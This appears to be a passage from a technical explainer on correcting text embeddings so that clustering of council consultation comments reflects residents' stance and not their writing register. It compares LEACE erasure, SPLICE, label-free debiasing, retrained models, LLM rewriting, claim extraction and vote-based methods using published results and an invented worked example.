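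With two labels, this removes one dimension out of several hundred. Applying the formula requires only a comment's embedding, so the officer can fit it on a labelled sample and apply it to the rest. But the guarantee is exact only for the comments used in the fitting. With 200 labelled comments and 768 dimensions, the formal and informal averages will also differ by chance in many directions, so the eraser may leave some of the register in place and remove a little other information.

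The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) points out that nonlinear ones can often still recover the property, which can affect clustering. Suppose that, along some direction, formal comments lie at 0, while half the informal ones lie at −1 (text-message spelling) and half at +1 (long rambling sentences). The formal and informal averages are both 0, so LEACE leaves this direction unchanged, but k-means with three groups could still separate the styles. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) offers a method that guarantees complete erasure, but only if the user knows the full distribution of the embeddings, which is difficult to estimate from a small sample.

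### Results for policy texts and court cases

The best evidence that LEACE improves clustering comes from Fan and colleagues, who tested it with ten embedding models. They combined newspaper articles, summaries of congressional bills and presidential executive orders, labelled with the same 21 policy categories, such as education. They ran k-means with 21 groups before and after using LEACE to erase information about each text's source from the embeddings, then compared the groups with the categories. The table gives purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common category in their group, for two of the models.

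| Sources combined | all-mpnet-base-v2, before | After | Multilingual E5-large, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and newspapers | 0.365 | 0.504 | 0.224 | 0.373 |
| Orders and newspapers | 0.377 | 0.444 | 0.273 | 0.283 |
| Bills and orders | 0.461 | 0.493 | 0.327 | 0.366 |
| All three | 0.334 | 0.481 | 0.211 | 0.297 |

Every model improved on every combination. With all three sources, purity rose by between 0.09 and 0.16. For all-mpnet-base-v2, the adjusted Rand index about doubled, from 0.130 to 0.259. It was still far below 1, so differences between sources only partly explain why the groups didn't match the categories.

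Erasing language had a much larger effect. The task was to find the translation of a Swiss court summary in a mixed collection. Multilingual E5-base ranked the right text first in 18% of searches between German and French before erasure and in 75% afterwards. For E5-large, the figure for German and Italian rose from 18% to 83%. The mainly English model all-mpnet-base-v2 improved only from 2% to 5% on German and French. Erasure can remove a difference that hides similar meanings, but it can't help much if the model never represented the two texts' meanings similarly.

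The US Supreme Court summaries are a closer test of style, because they are all in English. With all-mpnet-base-v2, erasing the source raised the success rate from 26% to 34% between LexisNexis and Wikipedia, and from 72% to 78% between LexisNexis and Oyez. Most of the gap between the two pairs remained, probably because of the facts each source selects or differences in style that a linear method can't remove.

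But when Fan and colleagues erased the source of English news articles, searches did not improve. The articles came from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful of articles each. Fan and colleagues also cite mixed results for LEACE from *Language Concept Erasure for Language-invariant Dense Retrieval* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which instead proposes penalising correlation between embeddings and language labels during training. Small categories are a problem for the officer too. Erasing register needs only two labels, but a consultation might include a dozen dialects with five comments each, or hundreds of individual authors.

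The gains also depended on how dominant the unwanted property was. Across the court and news collections, the share of variance along the strongest direction in the embeddings correlated at 0.79 with the percentage improvement in search. Register probably influences embeddings less than language does in most consultations, so the gains there are likely to be smaller. Deleting the strongest direction outright is risky. Performance on standard benchmarks fell sharply when Fan and colleagues tried it, and in a consultation that direction might represent the main argument.

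LEACE left benchmark scores almost unchanged. Fan and colleagues fitted erasers on their own collections and applied them to two models' embeddings of other texts, and no score on eight legal and news search tasks fell by more than 0.01. This shows that the method does little general damage, but the benchmarks don't test whether an eraser also removes opinions correlated with the erased property.

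All these experiments erased source or language. These labels usually come with the data and sort texts into clear categories, but someone has to judge the register of each comment, and many comments fall between registers. Fan and colleagues did not test erasing individual writers' register or dialect, so their results make it plausible that this would work but don't show how well.

### When register and opinion go together

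The main objection to erasure is that removing style can remove part of the opinion. In the 100 invented comments on the street closure, for example, supporters tend to write more formally than opponents, so removing formality can also remove part of the difference between their opinions.

Suppose an embedding represents stance as +1 for support and −1 for opposition, before any scaling for strength. The formal comments then average +0.64 on stance, the informal ones −0.33, and all 100 comments +0.20. LEACE has to make the formal and informal averages equal in every dimension, including this one, so it lowers the stance value of every formal comment by 0.44 and raises that of every informal comment by 0.53.

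| Comments | Number | Stance value before | After erasing register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, for | 45 | +1 | +0.56 |
| Informal, for | 15 | +1 | +1.53 |
| Formal, against | 10 | −1 | −1.44 |
| Informal, against | 30 | −1 | −0.47 |

The variance in stance falls from 0.96 to 0.73, a drop of about 24%, which is the square of the correlation between stance and register (0.49). The register value becomes the same for everyone.

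Without noise, all the supporters remain above zero after erasure and all the opponents remain below it, so k-means puts all 100 comments in the right group. Before erasure, it grouped them by register and misplaced 25.

However, erasure also shrinks the distance between the closest supporters and opponents from 2 to about 1, so noise can more easily put comments in the wrong group. If the stance values also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5, k-means misplaces about 12 comments after erasure. With the same noise, it would misplace only about two if the embeddings contained no register and the stance values were intact.

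Erasure also changes whose comments are misplaced. Grouping by register misplaces people who write unlike most of their own side. After erasure, nearly all the misplaced comments come from people who write like most of their side (formal supporters and informal opponents), because LEACE removes part of their opinion along with register.

Experiments with real text confirm that how much useful information is lost depends on the correlation. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from short biographies, the accuracy of predicting a person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, varied the correlation, using biographies and toxic comments in three languages. LEACE removed more of the useful information as the correlation grew. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations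 via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) reports the same pattern for other erasure methods.

### Keeping the opinion while removing register

One way to avoid this loss is to estimate the effect of register from matched rewrites. The officer takes a few hundred comments, has each one rewritten in the other register, and fits LEACE on the originals and rewrites together. Every opinion appears once in formal and once in informal language, so stance and register are uncorrelated in the fitting data. In the invented example, the formal and informal averages then differ only in register. The eraser leaves the stance values at +1 and −1, and with the same noise, k-means misplaces about two comments instead of 12.

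A classifier could still guess register from these embeddings with some success, because supporters in this consultation tend to write formally. This is the desired result, since the remaining clue to register is the opinion itself, which the embeddings should keep.

The Swiss court collections were similar. They included many summaries in both languages, and for the others, Fan and colleagues chose at random which language to keep. The language of a summary was therefore almost unrelated to its subject, which may help explain why erasure worked so well. It also means that the main objection hardly applies to the data that produced the largest gains in their study.

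The method depends on the quality of the rewrites. If a language model makes every informal version less enthusiastic, LEACE will treat enthusiasm as part of register. If the informal versions are caricatures, LEACE may remove the exaggerated features and leave the residents' own habits in place. Rewrites can go wrong even when the instructions are simple. In *LLM-Assisted Content Conditional Debiasing for Fair Text Embedding*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked language models to rewrite news sentences in male, female and neutral versions, changing only gendered words. In one of their examples, the politician Rumsfeld becomes "Rachel" in the female version and "the individual" in the neutral one.

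The training goal also matters. Deng and colleagues used their rewrites to train a model to place the male and female versions of a sentence equally far from the neutral version, which preserves information about gender instead of removing it. An equivalent rule for register wouldn't help the officer. In the invented example, formal comments have a register value of +0.4 and informal ones −0.4, so both are already equally far from a neutral comment at 0, yet k-means still groups them by register.

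The officer can also protect the opinion by separating the comments by stance before erasing anything. If people or a language model have labelled every comment as for or against, the officer can fit one eraser on the supporters' comments and another on the opponents'. Each set contains only one stance, so removing register can't remove the difference between the two sides. It could still remove an argument that mostly formal writers make, such as an objection based on planning law.

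Holsteg and colleagues propose a third approach, a variant of LEACE called SPLICE, which also keeps the covariance between the embeddings and a second label, here stance, the same. In one test, they removed gender stereotypes about professions from language models while trying to keep factual information, such as that a waitress is a woman. In Llama 3 8B, a one-point rise in a profession's factual score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19.0. This fell to 7.7 after LEACE but only to 13.4 after SPLICE. In Llama 2 7B, SPLICE raised the figure from 15.7 to 24.3, so it can also exaggerate the information it is meant to preserve.

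SPLICE doesn't recover the information that LEACE loses. Holsteg and colleagues prove that an ordinary linear classifier, retrained without a penalty on large weights, makes the same predictions after either method. In the invented example, SPLICE would only stretch or shrink the remaining differences in stance, and k-means would misplace the same 12 comments. SPLICE could do better when the comments also differ in their arguments, because stretching the stance direction would give stance more weight relative to those differences. But SPLICE needs stance labels, and an officer who already has them for every comment doesn't need clustering to sort the comments by stance.

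### Erasing style without labels

If labelling register is impractical, other text by the same people might serve instead. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, tried this with answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. They embedded each answer **x** and its author's profile text **h**, and calculated the matrix

$$\Omega=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf x_i\mathbf h_i^{\top}$$

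This matrix shows which directions in the answers vary together with directions in the profiles. The method, called H-SAL, removes the 50 strongest of these from the answers' embeddings. The researchers then used a classifier to predict whether readers found each answer helpful, and measured how much its rate of correct predictions differed between groups of users.

On the programming site Stack Overflow, the gap between users from different countries fell from 11.5 to 2.0 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 67.4% to 65.1%. With country labels, the same family of methods reduced the gap only to 3.4 points. On the mathematics site, the gap fell from 9.7 to 4.2 points and accuracy from 61.0% to 57.1%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the mathematics classifier lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. On the site about English, the gap hardly changed.

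For a consultation, the officer could replace the profiles with residents' answers to an unrelated question. But H-SAL removes whatever the two texts have in common, which may include much more than style. If shopkeepers mention their shops in both answers and oppose the closure, the method could remove the part of the embedding that represents their objection. Shao and colleagues used only profile text and leave open whether writing style would work as the signal. Without labels, the officer can't tell from the procedure itself what it has removed.

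### Training a model to ignore style

A more ambitious solution is to retrain the embedding model. Adeola created FOF-80M this way, using 66,610 sets of texts from FOF-Bench. The training rewarded the model for placing the faithful rewrite in each set closer to the original than the near-copy with one false fact.

| Test | Before training | FOF-80M |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of the same text in different styles | 0.79 | 0.96 |
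| Faithful rewrite closer than the false near-copy | 0.4% | 29.4% |
| Nearest texts that come from the same source | 98.8% | 88.4% |
| Accuracy on entailment, contradiction or neither | 71% | 53% |

The near-copy is still closer in about 71% of cases, so the training only partly achieved its aim. The rise in similarity between styles from 0.79 to 0.96 also overstates the improvement, because FOF-80M gives higher similarity scores to most pairs of texts. For this reason, Adeola warns against comparing raw scores between the two models.

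The last row is the most worrying for opinion grouping. For this result, Adeola trained a classifier on the embeddings of sentence pairs to predict whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The average similarity of contradictory pairs rose from 0.30 to 0.80, while that of pairs where one sentence implies the other rose from 0.52 to 0.89, so the gap shrank from 0.22 to 0.08. A model like this might bring formal and informal supporters closer together, but also bring their opponents closer to them.

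FOF-80M also gives lower scores when one text leaves out details that the other includes. In training, faithful rewrites were supposed to keep every fact, so the model learned to treat an omission as a difference in meaning. A comment like "close it, it's safer" may therefore seem unlike a letter that makes the same point with many examples. These drawbacks come from one small model trained on rewrites that nobody checked by hand, so better data might reduce them.

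### Rewriting comments or extracting their claims

The officer could have a language model rewrite every comment in plain, neutral English and then embed the rewrites, instead of correcting the vectors. This needs no register labels and can handle many styles at once. The closest evidence that it helps is the dialect search test described earlier, in which translating articles into standard German greatly improved the results.

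The rewriting may work less well for some residents than for others, because language models can struggle with dialect and produce rewrites that are fluent but wrong. In African American English, "they be closing the street" means they close it regularly. If a model changes this to "they are closing the street", a complaint about repeated closures becomes a remark about a single one. Rewriting can also remove hedging and anger, which the council may want to know about.

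The officer can measure these errors by having speakers of the dialect compare a sample of rewrites with the originals. The officer should report the error rate for each group of residents separately, because the overall rate could be 3% even if the rate is 20% among the few who write in dialect. Even error-free rewriting won't make the embeddings more sensitive to stance.

Extracting claims goes further by using a language model to reduce each comment to the points it makes, such as "opposes the closure" and "expects shops to lose trade". The officer then groups the claims or counts them directly. *ArguAgent* (2026), a tool that forms discussion groups of science students with different views, uses claims in this way. Its developers first tried grouping students' answers by embedding similarity, but "Objects DO change shape" and "Objects DON'T change shape" scored as highly similar. They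 found that claims extracted by a language model distinguished such positions more reliably.

Reducing a comment to a short list of claims loses tone, emphasis and the connections between a person's reasons. It also makes errors harder to notice, because a claim can be clearly worded even when the model misunderstood the comment. The officer should keep each claim linked to the original comment.

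### Instructions, stance training and votes

Some embedding models accept an instruction with the text, so the officer could ask for embeddings that reflect stance. Such instructions alone have only a limited effect. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, asked models to find arguments that support or attack a claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the results were on the right topic but took the wrong side. When they deleted the stance word from the instruction, the similarity to these wrong results changed by an average of only 0.036.

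*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports much better results with a different set-up. The researchers instructed models to classify stance, then used texts that people had labelled as for or against a topic to compute an average embedding for each side. They gave each new text the stance whose average was closer. Four models, including Qwen3-Embedding-8B, were right 84% to 90% of the time. Much of this success may come from the labelled examples, which establish where the two sides lie. But the examples could also reintroduce the influence of register. If most of the labelled supporters write formally, the average for support will reflect formal style as well as stance, so the officer should choose equal numbers of formal and informal examples for each side.

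Training on stance works better than instructions alone, but it can make a model more likely to confuse topics. Sparacino and colleagues reduced Qwen3-Embedding-8B's stance errors from 39.7% to 2% by training it on arguments for and against the same claims. On another set of arguments, however, the share of results with the right stance but the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. More varied training data reduced this problem in sufficiently powerful models. Confusing topics matters less in a consultation on one proposal, but the model might also become worse at distinguishing the reasons people give.

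A model trained on stance in one setting may also fail in another. Blair and colleagues found that Ghafouri and colleagues' model, which was trained on debate arguments, was poor at predicting which statements people would endorse on deliberation platforms. Blair and colleagues then trained their own model on opinions, each paired with a reworded version and a version stating the opposite view, and it improved predictions across their 11 datasets.

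Where participants had voted on statements about a topic, Blair and colleagues used the votes to learn which few directions in the original embeddings predicted agreement, and ignored the rest. This outperformed their retrained model. In the example where the original embeddings placed a reversed opinion closer than a reworded one, the reversed opinion's similarity score fell from 0.87 to −0.74, and the reworded one's rose from 0.82 to 0.99.

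The officer could also group residents by their votes alone, as Polis does. But votes don't show people's reasons, and residents who only send a letter wouldn't appear in the groups. Votes also can't capture a concern that nobody has put into a statement. Learning directions from votes partly solves these problems, because it can place a letter near the voters who seem to share the writer's view. However, it needs new votes for each topic, and if supporters and opponents write differently, the learned directions may include differences in register.

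### Choosing a method after the audit

The council may not need clusters. If it only wants to know how many residents are for or against, using a stance classifier or a language model with a hand-checked sample is more direct than repairing the embeddings. If it wants to know people's reasons, the best method depends on the results of the rewriting test and the labelled sample.

| Result of the audit | What to try first | Main cost or risk |
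|---|---|---|
| Changing register moves few more comments than rewording does, and the clusters match stance | Keep the embeddings and clusters | A small sample can miss a problem that affects few residents |
| Register moves many comments, and stance also moves a fair number | Erase register with LEACE, fitted on matched rewrites | A few hundred rewrites that people have checked |
| Register moves many comments, but stance moves hardly any | Label stance first, then erase register and cluster the reasons within each side | Stance errors, and the loss of arguments linked to register |
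| Neither moves many comments | Treat the clusters as themes and report stance separately | Labelling every comment for stance |
| Comments in dialect or non-standard spelling end up apart from others with the same view | Extract claims, with speakers of the dialect checking a sample | Misread comments, especially from small groups |
| One resident's comments form a cluster | Count residents instead of comments, or limit each resident's comments before clustering | Some of that resident's points may drop out |

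If stance and register are strongly correlated in the labelled sample, the officer should avoid fitting LEACE directly on the residents' comments. If the correlation were 0.8, LEACE would remove 64% of the variance in stance.

The officer can test any of these methods by repeating the audit on comments that were not used to fit it. In the earlier example of 40 rewritten comments, changing the register moved 12 more comments than rewording did, and reversing the stance moved six more than rewording. If the register figure falls to two and the stance figure stays at six or rises, the method has reduced the influence of register without weakening stance. If both fall to two, the method has probably removed some of the opinion along with the style.
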